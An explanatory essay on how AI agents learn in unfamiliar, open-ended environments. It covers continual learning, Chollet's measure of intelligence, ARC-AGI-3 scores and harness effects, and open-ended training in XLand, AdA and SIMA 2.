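In Kumar and colleagues' work, the designer chooses the limit on the agent's capacity. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead derives a limit from the fact that an agent is part of its world.

Their environment is a kind of computer. It is universal, meaning it can run any algorithm, and local, meaning every part changes by the same rule, based only on nearby parts. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. Some patterns can work as a general-purpose computer, so a finite region of the grid could in principle run an agent. The cells inside the region would be the agent's memory, and other cells would carry its observations and actions.

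Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process, as the robot in the office building does, but one with infinitely many states. They also prove that there are always sequences of behaviour the agent cannot produce, because its memory is finite. Making the agent larger raises this limit but does not remove it. These results are not surprising, since a finite part of an infinite world must be smaller than the whole. Whether the limit matters depends on the agent's goal.

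The goal they study is interactivity, which they define using description length. Take the complete record of what an agent will observe and do over some future period. Its interactivity is

K(future) − K(future | past),

where K(future) is the description length of this record, and K(future | past) is its description length when the program can also read the record of the agent's past.

An agent that repeats one action forever in an unchanging room scores about zero because both program lengths are very small. An agent that acts on a million fresh coin flips also scores about zero because both lengths are about a million bits. But an agent that plays back a million coin flips it recorded earlier scores nearly a million, because the shortest program needs about a million bits without the past and only a short instruction to copy the recording with it. A high score therefore requires complicated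 behaviour that the past makes predictable.

The playback example also shows a weakness in the measure, because few people would describe playing back a recording as adaptation. Lewandowski and colleagues claim that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting, but they describe this claim as speculative.

They also prove that an agent seeking interactivity is limited by its capacity, and that it does worse than it could if it stops learning. The second result comes largely from the way they estimate interactivity. No program can calculate description lengths in general, so they take the prediction errors of a predictor frozen at the present moment and subtract the errors of one that keeps learning. An agent whose predictor stops learning therefore scores zero by definition. The proof applies to agents with this goal and does not show that a robot washing dishes must keep learning.

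The experiment had no outside environment. An agent observed only its own actions and had to choose actions that a predictor could follow if it kept learning but not if it was frozen. The experiment compared two kinds of network for choosing the actions. A deep linear network can only multiply and add. A deep nonlinear network, the kind that most AI systems use, also applies a simple nonlinear function after each layer, which here turned negative numbers into zero.

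The linear network sustained its interactivity by producing actions that followed a changing wave. The nonlinear network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable pattern. Widening the linear network helped a little, and adding layers helped a lot. Extra layers let a linear network change faster, although they do not let it compute anything that a single layer cannot.

This suggests that standard networks are poorly suited to endless adaptation. Linear networks are far too simple to interpret a street scene, so the result isn't a reason for engineers to switch to them. The predictor in the experiment was linear, which may have favoured the linear network.

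### Networks that stop learning

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which Sutton co-wrote, gives evidence of the same weakness on more familiar tasks. Standard networks that kept learning from ImageNet photographs and in reinforcement learning problems gradually lost plasticity, the ability to learn new things, until they learned no better than a network with few layers. This happened with many variations of the network and the learning algorithm.

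Catastrophic forgetting is a separate problem, in which a network loses what it learned earlier when it learns something new. Javed says this happens if an engineer updates a whole model on a single new example.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that networks lose plasticity because training gradually uses up the variety in their initial random weights. The standard training method, backpropagation, relies on this variety as it adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to an error. Continual backpropagation, the remedy that he and his colleagues propose, does the same but also keeps adding new units with random weights. Ordinary training then tests whether the new units are useful.

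Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" too. He would give each weight its own step size, which the network would learn as it goes. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would barely change most of what the network has learned. The robot on the tiled floor would likewise learn how quickly to react, so no engineer would have to choose 0.4 for it.

The best-tested part of this approach is IDBD, an old algorithm of Sutton's that learns step sizes. In 2007, Sutton and colleagues found that it made a dramatic long-term difference on their black-and-white problem. In 2026, Sutton and Javed presented a version for neural networks, NetworkIDBD. The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) explains that standard methods attribute each error to all of a network's parameters, so the network also learns noise. NetworkIDBD credits only signals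 that predict something, and in the developers' own tests it found the real pattern where a standard method did not.

Javed says that developers can't simply add any of this to an existing language model. They would have to train a new one from scratch, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else. Sutton hopes to have far better continual learning in the next couple of years, so his confidence that forgetting is curable rests on small experiments rather than a working system the size of a language model.

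### Oak Lab's case against synthetic data

Sutton and Javed left the AI company Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. The lab's algorithms learn from experience without storing or replaying data, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026). Its ultimate goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Javed admits that this is impossible with current hardware, since storing the parameters alone would probably take more than 20 watts. He thinks it could be possible in five to ten years. In *The Oak Architecture*, a 2025 NeurIPS talk, Sutton described an agent in which every component learns continually, including the part that predicts the world and the part that forms new concepts.

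Sutton and Javed object to ending a model's training at release, not to training it on large amounts of text beforehand. A language model's weights do not change while people use it, and Sutton finds it strange that anyone expects PhD-level expertise from something that no longer learns. He credits language models with showing how much a system can gain from scale, but he thinks they will be limited by the internet, which contains far less than the world does.

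AI companies are trying to get past that limit with synthetic data, which is training data generated by programs. Sutton calls this "just a big mistake". He argues that a small program can produce only a small world, and that the errors in that world will matter. The simulated world will not include the wear in a particular robot's motors, or the thoughts of the investors he was talking to.

Javed's main objection is that people have to decide which synthetic data is good. He imagines a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Experts would have to work out how such a drone should fly before anyone could generate useful training data for it. A drone that learned from its own flights would not have to wait for the experts.

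Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, replied that newer self-driving car companies had trained their systems mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulators, compare them with real roads and correct them. He would prefer agents to build their own simulators from experience and correct them as they go. His answer implies that simulation can work where a company can afford enough engineers, so on this point they disagree more about cost than about whether simulation can work. Learning from experience has drawbacks too, since a drone that learns to fly by trial and error will crash.

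### Notes instead of new weights

A model may not need new weights to adapt. Huang pointed out that AI assistants already save memories about their users and learn from their context, the text a model is given when it answers. Developers can also add retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents and puts the relevant ones into the context. General skills then stay in the weights, and changing information goes into notes. If a user's working hours change, an assistant that manages the user's calendar needs only a new line of text. Adding that line does not damage what the model has already learned, so catastrophic forgetting is not a problem.

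The mathematical arguments for continual learning do not rule out an agent whose rule stays fixed while its memory changes. The robot that copies the last tile, for example, changes only the colour it has stored. Kumar and colleagues count everything an agent carries forward as part of its state, which would include notes, so by their definition a model with frozen weights and a growing notebook is still learning.

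Javed accepts that context can hold some of what an agent learns but insists that the weights have to change too. His example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet. Reading a note that said "watch your feet" would not have been enough. Sutton similarly notes that a language model formed its concepts while its weights were changing, and he wants that process to continue after release.

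The walking example is persuasive about physical skills but less so about office work, where much of what changes, such as a new refund policy or a client's preferences, is easy to write down. Notes are most likely to be inadequate when a job requires a skill or concept that the model lacks, because it can interpret them only with the concepts it already has. But a large model starts with so many concepts that it may not often lack one it needs.

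Both sides can cite Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Javed said in 2026 that, as he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and updates the weights in one batch. He counts this as real continual learning, so at least one company has found a use for changing a model's weights after release. But Cursor does this without Oak Lab's new algorithms, because pooling many users' data avoids the damage that single examples cause. Javed objects that one person cannot teach such a model something specific without competing with everyone else who uses it. A household robot would have the same difficulty, since every home's kitchen is different.

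A fair comparison would give two copies of one model the same computing budget and the same stream of work for several months. One copy would keep notes and the other would update its weights. The software around a model already allows note-keeping in tests such as ARC-AGI-3. If Sutton and Javed are right, the copy with notes should fall further behind as the work moves away from what the model originally learned.

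## The view that what matters is how fast an agent learns the unfamiliar

Sutton and Javed want agents that never stop learning. François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, cares more about how little experience an agent needs before it can do something new. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that researchers should not judge an AI's intelligence by its skill at particular tasks, because developers can achieve almost any level of skill by using enough data.

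### Buying skill

A chess program could store positions from expert games, each with the move the expert chose. In a new position, it would find the most similar stored one and copy the move. With a thousand games it would play terribly. If its developers added enough games, it might beat a grandmaster, but it would be no better at learning than before. If someone changed how the knight moves, the developers would have to collect a new set of games. Built-in knowledge can also increase a program's skill, as when grandmasters helped IBM's engineers tune Deep Blue.

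Closed games are the best place to gain skill through practice, because practice is easy to provide and the rules stay the same. But developers can't train a system on situations that nobody foresaw. Chollet therefore distinguishes the ability to handle new cases of a known task from the ability to handle a broad range of tasks, including situations the system's creators could not have anticipated. His examples of the second are a car that can drive itself anywhere and a household robot that can enter an unknown kitchen and make coffee.

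He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The definition accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience.

### Generalization difficulty

Chollet measures this last quantity, generalization difficulty, with description lengths:

GD(T, C, θ) = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

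- T is the task, and C is the curriculum, meaning the situations the system meets in training.
- θ is the level of skill the system has to reach when tested.
- Sol is the shortest program that reaches θ on T.
- TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the curriculum.
- H(Sol) is the description length of Sol, and H(Sol | TrainSol) is its description length when TrainSol is already available.

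The result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a robot learns to open doors in an office where every door has a lever handle, and the shortest program for opening the doors it will be tested on is 1,000 bits long. If the test doors differ only in having the lever on the other side, adapting the training program might take 50 extra bits, and the difficulty is 0.05. If they slide, revolve or need a badge, it might take 800, and the difficulty is 0.8.

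The shortest program for the curriculum leaves out whatever the curriculum didn't require. If every office door in the curriculum opened inwards, TrainSol would open every door the same way, and it would fail at the first one that opened outwards.

Chollet's full measure is roughly a system's skill at a task, multiplied by the generalization difficulty and divided by the sum of the system's prior knowledge and experience, then averaged over many tasks. More practice therefore lowers the score for a given level of skill, whereas Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's earlier measure scores success across environments without deducting for practice. Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure exactly for a real robot because, like interactivity, it depends on description lengths. It works as a guide to designing tests, which should use unfamiliar tasks and limit how much knowledge and practice can help.

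### A new video game in tens of hours

In 2026, Julian Togelius and colleagues proposed testing an agent by giving it a new video game and the tens of hours that a skilled person might take to learn it. OpenAI's program played 45,000 years of Dota 2, which is nearly 400 million hours, or about 20 million times as long as a 20-hour limit would allow.

The limit on hours works like the experience term in Chollet's measure, but prior knowledge is harder to control. People new to a game already know from other games that a red bar probably shows their health and that a locked door probably has a key somewhere. A language model has learned the same conventions from text about games. The game also has to be very new, because players soon post guides and videos that the next generation of models can learn from.

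### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published his own test, ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, and solving one takes only basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules. People need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 for an ARC-AGI-2 task.

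The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered straight away did badly for years. Progress came from models that reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o3, whose results appeared in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

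The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet started with Mike Knoop to run these tests, suspects that AI companies' models gained some of this skill by training on similar puzzles, perhaps without the companies intending it. Its technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could ask a model to invent and solve such puzzles, check the answers, train the model on the correct reasoning and repeat the process millions of times. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the colour code of the ARC files, calling 3 green and 6 magenta, although its instructions didn't mention the code. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC data, but it doesn't show how much the training helped.

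### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games. An in-house studio made 135 of them. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test companies' models over the internet, and keeps another 55 fully private for its contest.

On each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. If something on the screen is moving, it receives a short series of grids instead. It replies with one action. Depending on the game, the available actions can include pressing one of up to five keys, undoing the last move and clicking on a cell. The game doesn't advance while the agent thinks. Nobody tells the agent the rules, what the keys do or what counts as winning. The standard instructions state only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

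In the public game ls20, the screen looks like a maze seen from above. A sensible player starts by pressing each key. Four of them move a small block, and a bar at the edge of the screen shrinks with every move. A box in the bottom left corner contains a shape, and another shape sits inside a frame elsewhere in the maze. If the block goes to the frame right away, nothing happens. But when it crosses a patterned tile, the shape in the corner changes. Once the two shapes match, the block can enter the frame and the level ends. If the bar runs out first, the player loses one of three lives. Later levels add colours that also have to match, and squares that refill the bar.

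A player who ignores the bar runs out of moves, and one who thinks the corner box is decoration never finds out why the frame stays shut. A player pressing random keys wins the first level once in 355 attempts, but the studio checked that a million random moves would not win any of the later levels.

To measure how well people do, the foundation brought members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and had ten of them try each game without instructions. It kept a game only if at least two people finished every level. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. For each level, the foundation ranked the people who finished by how many actions they used. Its baseline was the number of actions used by the person at or just above the middle of that ranking, for example the third best of five.

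An agent's score on a level is the square of the ratio of the human baseline to the agent's number of actions. Only actions in the game count, so thinking for longer doesn't lower the score. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%. One that takes 100 would score 1%, but in practice the foundation stops an agent at five times the human number to save money. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes five fifteenths. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck therefore scores 40%.

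ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the early results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means that people had solved every game and supplied the baseline, not that the average person scored 100%. OpenAI later estimated that the testers averaged 48% on the public games.

### From half a percent to 100%

The first good results came from StochasticGoose, a small neural network with no language model, which scored 12.58% on three hidden games in a 2025 preview contest. It learned which actions made the screen change and tried many of them. The best large model at the launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. Its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 0.18% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

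Scores rose steeply from July. Comparing them requires knowing which harness each model used, meaning the software around the model that supplies its memory, its tools and the loop in which it acts. ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. The standard harness is minimal, works the same way for every company's model, and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The other, a provider adapter, uses the model company's own features for managing memory.

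The figures below come from ARC Prize's published results and from Faisal, but OpenAI ran the tests on the public games itself, using settings much like those of the later adapter.

| 2026 | Model | Games | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
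| July | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |

The contest has stricter rules, requiring entries to run on limited hardware without internet access. On December 4, the foundation announced that Tufa Labs, which had also built StochasticGoose, had won with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed.

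*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with one graphics processor and nine hours of computing. The entry runs a compressed version of an openly available language model. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules with short runs of actions, then save the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code to files. Frieder did not train the model on the test games.

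### The harness or the model

In July 2026, OpenAI explained the effect of memory in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. Its models reason privately before they act. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. In ls20, the model might have worked out that the patterned tile changes the shape, failed to write it down, and had to rediscover it later.

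OpenAI changed two settings. The first keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next. The second, called compaction, summarizes the record when it gets too long, whereas the official harness cuts off the beginning. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

The provider adapter does the same for GPT-6 Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes much of Astra's score to the adapter. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning switched off, but 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum reasoning. TNW also objects to the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. In the standard harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

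TNW is right about that comparison, but whether a score achieved with a harness is earned depends on what the harness contains. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness with three of the public games in mind, and the foundation then tested it on the others. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one variant of a game called TR87. On a variant of another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The first result partly reflected the intelligence of the researchers, who had found a strategy that suited some games and not others.

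The provider adapter contains no strategy and no information about the games, and it can preserve only what the model has already worked out. A person who plays ls20 also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapter makes the comparison with people fairer. Chollet made a similar distinction in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, when he ruled out harnesses made for the test but accepted general settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3.

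Better models also did better without the adapter, as the standard-harness column shows. Tufa Labs found something similar with the agent that led the contest at mid-year. According to ARC Prize, the team credited its gains to better base models and to giving the model images. It also reported that hand-crafted tools made the agent worse.

The standard harness is still useful for comparing different companies' models. It also tests whether a model can write notes good enough to replace its lost reasoning, which matters for any job too long to fit in the model's memory. Claude Fable 5.2 is the best at this, although GPT-6.2 Astra beats it when both can use their own memory features.

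### What the results overturn

The April 2026 version of *ARC-AGI-3* stated that even the latest reasoning models "show limited ability to cover novel domains". It also argued that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, is tied to knowledge of the subject. NYU put the point more simply in the title of its summary of work by Togelius and colleagues, *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*.

Five months later, GPT-6 Astra was learning unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It turned what it saw into logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game and plan its moves. So the general claim that AI cannot learn a new game without instructions is no longer true.

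The results also count against part of what Sutton and Javed believe. Astra's weights did not change while it played, yet it learned the rules of one game after another. But these games are short, and everything worth learning in them fits into a page of notes. A job that takes a person months to learn would be a harder test of whether an agent can learn with frozen weights.

The test that Togelius and colleagues proposed remains open. The games in it can run in real time and take tens of hours, while ARC-AGI-3 games wait for the player and usually take minutes. The closest result OpenAI mentions is GPT-5.6 Sol's win in a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But this game is also turn-based, and its predecessor is so popular that the model had surely read a lot about it.

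*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats efficiency in actions as efficiency in learning. But Chollet's own formula for learning efficiency puts both prior knowledge and earlier practice in the denominator, and the ARC-AGI-3 score leaves them out. A model that had practised on ten thousand similar games would get the same credit as one that had never seen anything like them. Developers had the 25 public games to imitate for more than five months before Astra's result. If OpenAI trained Astra on imitations, some of the model's skill came from that practice rather than from efficient learning.

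The foundation tried to make this difficult by giving the private games mechanics that barely overlap with those of the public ones. It considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions placed end to end. This is a practical version of the description-length idea in Chollet's formula. Practice on imitations could still teach general habits, such as trying every key first, that help in any game of this kind. Those habits are also useful outside the test, so such training would weaken the result more as a measure of Chollet's efficiency than as evidence of what the model can do.

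The score also leaves out money. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it covered all 55. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or roughly $13 to $21 per game.

### New games that are still closed

Even if all these results are correct, they may not tell us much about how an agent would learn in a street or a kitchen. An ARC-AGI-3 game is new to the player but closed in every other respect. It has at most seven kinds of action, its rules were fixed before play began, and the software determines exactly when the player has won. A player who does badly on a level can restart it.

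The games are also unusually clear, in that each is known to have a solution. The foundation tested 414 candidates on people, sent those that too few could solve back to their designers, and ended up with 135 games. A player can therefore be sure that an ordinary person solved the game within half an hour. A driver at a badly marked road closure can't be sure that the cones were placed correctly or that a good route exists.

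But the objection goes too far if it puts ARC-AGI-3 in the same class as chess. Kaelbling and colleagues' robot started with a complete list of possible states, and AlphaGo started with the rules of Go. An agent in ls20 gets neither. It has to work out that the corner box matters and the colour of the walls does not. Jaeger and colleagues call this relevance realization and believe that no algorithm does it. Models now do it well when a few dozen things are on the screen. A kitchen contains far more, most of it irrelevant, and ARC-AGI-3 deliberately leaves that difficulty out. It is meant to test reasoning rather than perception, so it excludes real-time play, language and recognizable objects.

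Success in these games shows that AI can work out unfamiliar rules from a few observations, so an inability to do this no longer explains the gap between closed and open environments. If a robot fails in a new kitchen, the reason may instead be that it sees badly, that its mistakes have serious consequences, or that nobody can say exactly what a clean kitchen is.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organizers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe the benchmark's subject as open-ended innovation.

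Such a test will be harder to score. ARC-AGI-3 can compare an agent with a person because both are trying to reach the same winning screen, which an invention doesn't have. The designers could ask people to judge the ideas, which makes scores less certain, or they could set problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. AI already does very well at problems with easily checked solutions. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team takes the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, as a sign that AI can work through open problems once someone has formalized them. In Savage's terms, formalizing a problem means choosing a small world, and an agent in the open world has to do that for itself.

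## The view that enough variety in training closes the gap

Chollet counts practice against an agent because enough practice can produce skill without any ability to learn. Other researchers think practice creates the ability to learn if it is varied enough. They attribute AI's failures in the open world to training each system in a single game, simulator or laboratory.

A robot that practises fetching milk in one kitchen, where the fridge is to the left of the sink, can succeed by finding the sink and turning left. That shortcut will fail in a kitchen where the fridge is somewhere else. If the robot practises in ten thousand kitchens, no such shortcut works in all of them, and the simplest rule that does is to look for the fridge. The dispute is over how far this benefit extends beyond ordinary kitchens and where so many training kitchens would come from.

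### Randomizing a simulator

Simulated kitchens are easy to produce, but they never look or behave quite like real ones. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects in simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, instead of making the simulator more realistic. The idea behind this technique, called domain randomization, is that if a simulator varies enough, the real world will amount to one more variation for the network. Their network had trained on no real images, but it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres, even when other items partly hid them. A robot then used it to grasp objects in a cluttered scene.

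In this experiment, only the ability to locate objects had to transfer. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes later work that went further. One group varied how simulated objects move and trained a robotic arm to bring objects to a chosen spot. Another used real-world data to correct the range of variations. A method called automatic domain randomization gradually makes the simulated environments harder.

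Engineers still choose which features vary in training. If they randomize the colour of the floor but not its grip, a robot may cope with floors of any colour but slip on wet tile.

### Obstacle courses that change with the walker

Most random tasks are also too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that invents tasks while agents learn to solve them. The agents are two-legged figures that walk across two-dimensional obstacle courses. POET maintains many pairs, each with one course and one agent learning to cross it. It makes small random changes to the courses and favours new ones that some agents handle much better than others.

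POET also moves agents to different courses from time to time. An agent that has practised on stumps might be a better starting point for a course with wide gaps than the agent that has trained on gaps all along. According to *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), these transfers led to solutions for courses that direct training could not solve.

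*Enhanced POET* (2020) compares the ambition to natural evolution, in which tree leaves posed a problem and giraffes and caterpillars were two of the solutions. POET's results are much more modest. It produces specialists, each good at its own kind of course, and Hughes and colleagues expect it to run out of new challenges once its agents can cross every terrain its settings allow.

### XLand

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke et al., 2021) describes an attempt by DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team to train a single agent to do well across a huge range of tasks. The team built XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which each task combines a landscape, a game and the policies of any other players. The landscapes consist of tiles and ramps, and contain objects in four shapes and three colours. A game gives each player a goal made of simple relations such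 as holding, seeing or being near something. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, who tries to stay unseen.

These few ingredients combine into a vast number of tasks. A nine-by-nine-tile landscape has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts, and more than 10³⁷ two-player games are possible. The agent sees the scene from its own position and receives a description of its goal, but it never sees its reward, so it has to judge for itself whether it has succeeded.

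During training, a filter tests each proposed task by running the agent on it ten times and comparing its results with those of a player that acts at random. The filter accepts the task if the random player does badly and the agent reliably beats it but seldom gets a high score. The tasks therefore get harder as the agent improves. When the team removed the filter in a separate experiment, scores on the harder test tasks fell by about 65%. The team trained several agents at once with different filter settings, copied the better ones, and repeated the process for five generations. Agents in each new generation began by imitating the best agent from the previous one.

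The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the 11,746 test tasks, none of which it had trained on. The team examined the failed tasks and found them impossible even for a person. Earning some reward is a low bar, though, because an agent only has to satisfy its goal for a single moment in a two-minute game. The team also used other trained agents to estimate the best achievable scores, and the final agent reached at least 82% of that level in about nine games out of ten.

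The team also wrote 42 tasks by hand, some of which the task generator could not have produced. In one, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor that had no ramp. Every training landscape with an upper floor had included a ramp. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed with one end on the upper floor, then used a gadget to freeze the slab in place and walked up it.

This resembles the engine block and coconut example of Roli and colleagues, who said that a robot could find such a solution only by luck. The team leaves open whether the agent was looking for a hidden ramp or was throwing things about because nothing else had worked. But the agent's internal estimate of its future reward jumped once the slab had landed, so it had recognized an improvised ramp as useful.

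### AdA and learning to learn

XLand's successor added hidden rules. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes AdA, an agent that has to discover these rules. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, one rule replaces them with a purple cube. Some combinations lead to dead ends. The new version of XLand allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and AdA's training drew on a pool of 25 billion.

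In training, AdA got between one and six attempts at each task. The world reset after every attempt, but AdA's memory did not, so it could use the early attempts to experiment and the later ones to apply what it had found. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning. Training slowly changes the network's weights over billions of steps so that it can then learn a new task within minutes while its weights stay fixed.

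On 30 hand-written tasks outside the training set, AdA improved from one attempt to the next at least as steeply as human players did. The comparison slightly favours AdA, because the people reported a lag in the controls. Still, the result shows that varied training can produce fast learning, so the two explanations of the gap are largely compatible here. Chollet could accept the result and still object to how much practice AdA needed, which was 100 billion steps in the same simulator.

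The team also tested directly whether variety helps. Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents of the same size trained on 200 million. The difference was greatest on the tasks where agents scored worst, and a larger network gained more from the additional tasks than a smaller one.

The new tasks in that comparison came from the same generator as the training tasks. Training on billions of tasks had taught AdA to experiment with hidden rules, but it failed one of the hand-written tasks that people solved. That task required the player to use one object as a tool to move another, which almost never happens in XLand.

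### What makes a system open-ended

AdA kept acquiring new abilities for the first month of training, and then its progress levelled off. Hughes and colleagues use such cases to explain their definition of an open-ended system as one whose products remain both novel and learnable to some observer. The products can be anything that comes in a series, such as aircraft designs or successive versions of an agent. The observer studies the first t products and tries to predict a later one, product T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's prediction error, and let E denote its expected value.

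- The series is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later product T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Someone who stops studying will always meet something harder to predict.
- The series is learnable if E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T. Studying more of the series always makes a later product easier to predict.

AlphaGo passes the test for human observers. Its successive versions played moves that professionals thought unlikely, and people who studied those moves improved, but later versions could still beat them. A television showing random static fails because, once viewers have learned that every dot is random, no later picture is harder to predict than an earlier one. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels also fails, because watching earlier channels doesn't help a viewer predict the next one.

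Go is a closed game, so a system can be open-ended in this sense without ever encountering anything its designers did not plan for. The definition describes what a training process keeps producing, and meeting it does not show that an agent could cope with a real street. Hughes and colleagues call AlphaGo narrow. They also allow that a system may be open-ended only for a time, which they estimate at about a month for AdA. Ordinary language models do not meet the definition, because they learn from a fixed collection of data that an observer could in principle learn too. Hughes and colleagues think retraining on new data, or a way of checking new ideas against evidence, could change that.

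### What the internet teaches an agent

The internet's text, pictures and video contain far more variety than XLand's shapes and ramps. But a system that learns from them sees other people's actions and never learns what its own would have done. In *SIMA 2*, DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) measured how much this matters by giving Google's Gemini models control of a keyboard and mouse in ten virtual environments, including seven commercial video games. Without training on gameplay, a small Gemini model completed 3.2% of the tasks and a larger one 7.0%, even though the team had worked hard on the models' instructions.

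The team concluded that acting in such worlds is a separate skill that requires its own training, which was true of the models of 2025. Newer models have learned the games of ARC-AGI-3, but those games do not run in real time.

SIMA 2 is the small Gemini model after further training, mostly on recordings of people playing, followed by reinforcement learning. It completed about twice as many tasks as SIMA 1, which had learned language only from descriptions of gameplay. SIMA 2 could also apply what Gemini had learned from the internet to its play. All the gameplay instructions in its training were in English, but it followed instructions in French and Mandarin, and it chopped down a tree when a user sent emojis of an axe and a tree. The further training lowered its scores by about 15% on a mathematics test and almost 20% on a science test.

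The team then tested SIMA 2 in games left out of its gameplay training. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 could do two of 50 kinds of task, and SIMA 2 could do 26. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up something right beside it, while SIMA 2 could find a campfire and use unfamiliar menus. On their first attempts, people who had never played these games succeeded at only 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. The team suggests that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a human beginner but warns against reading much into the comparison.

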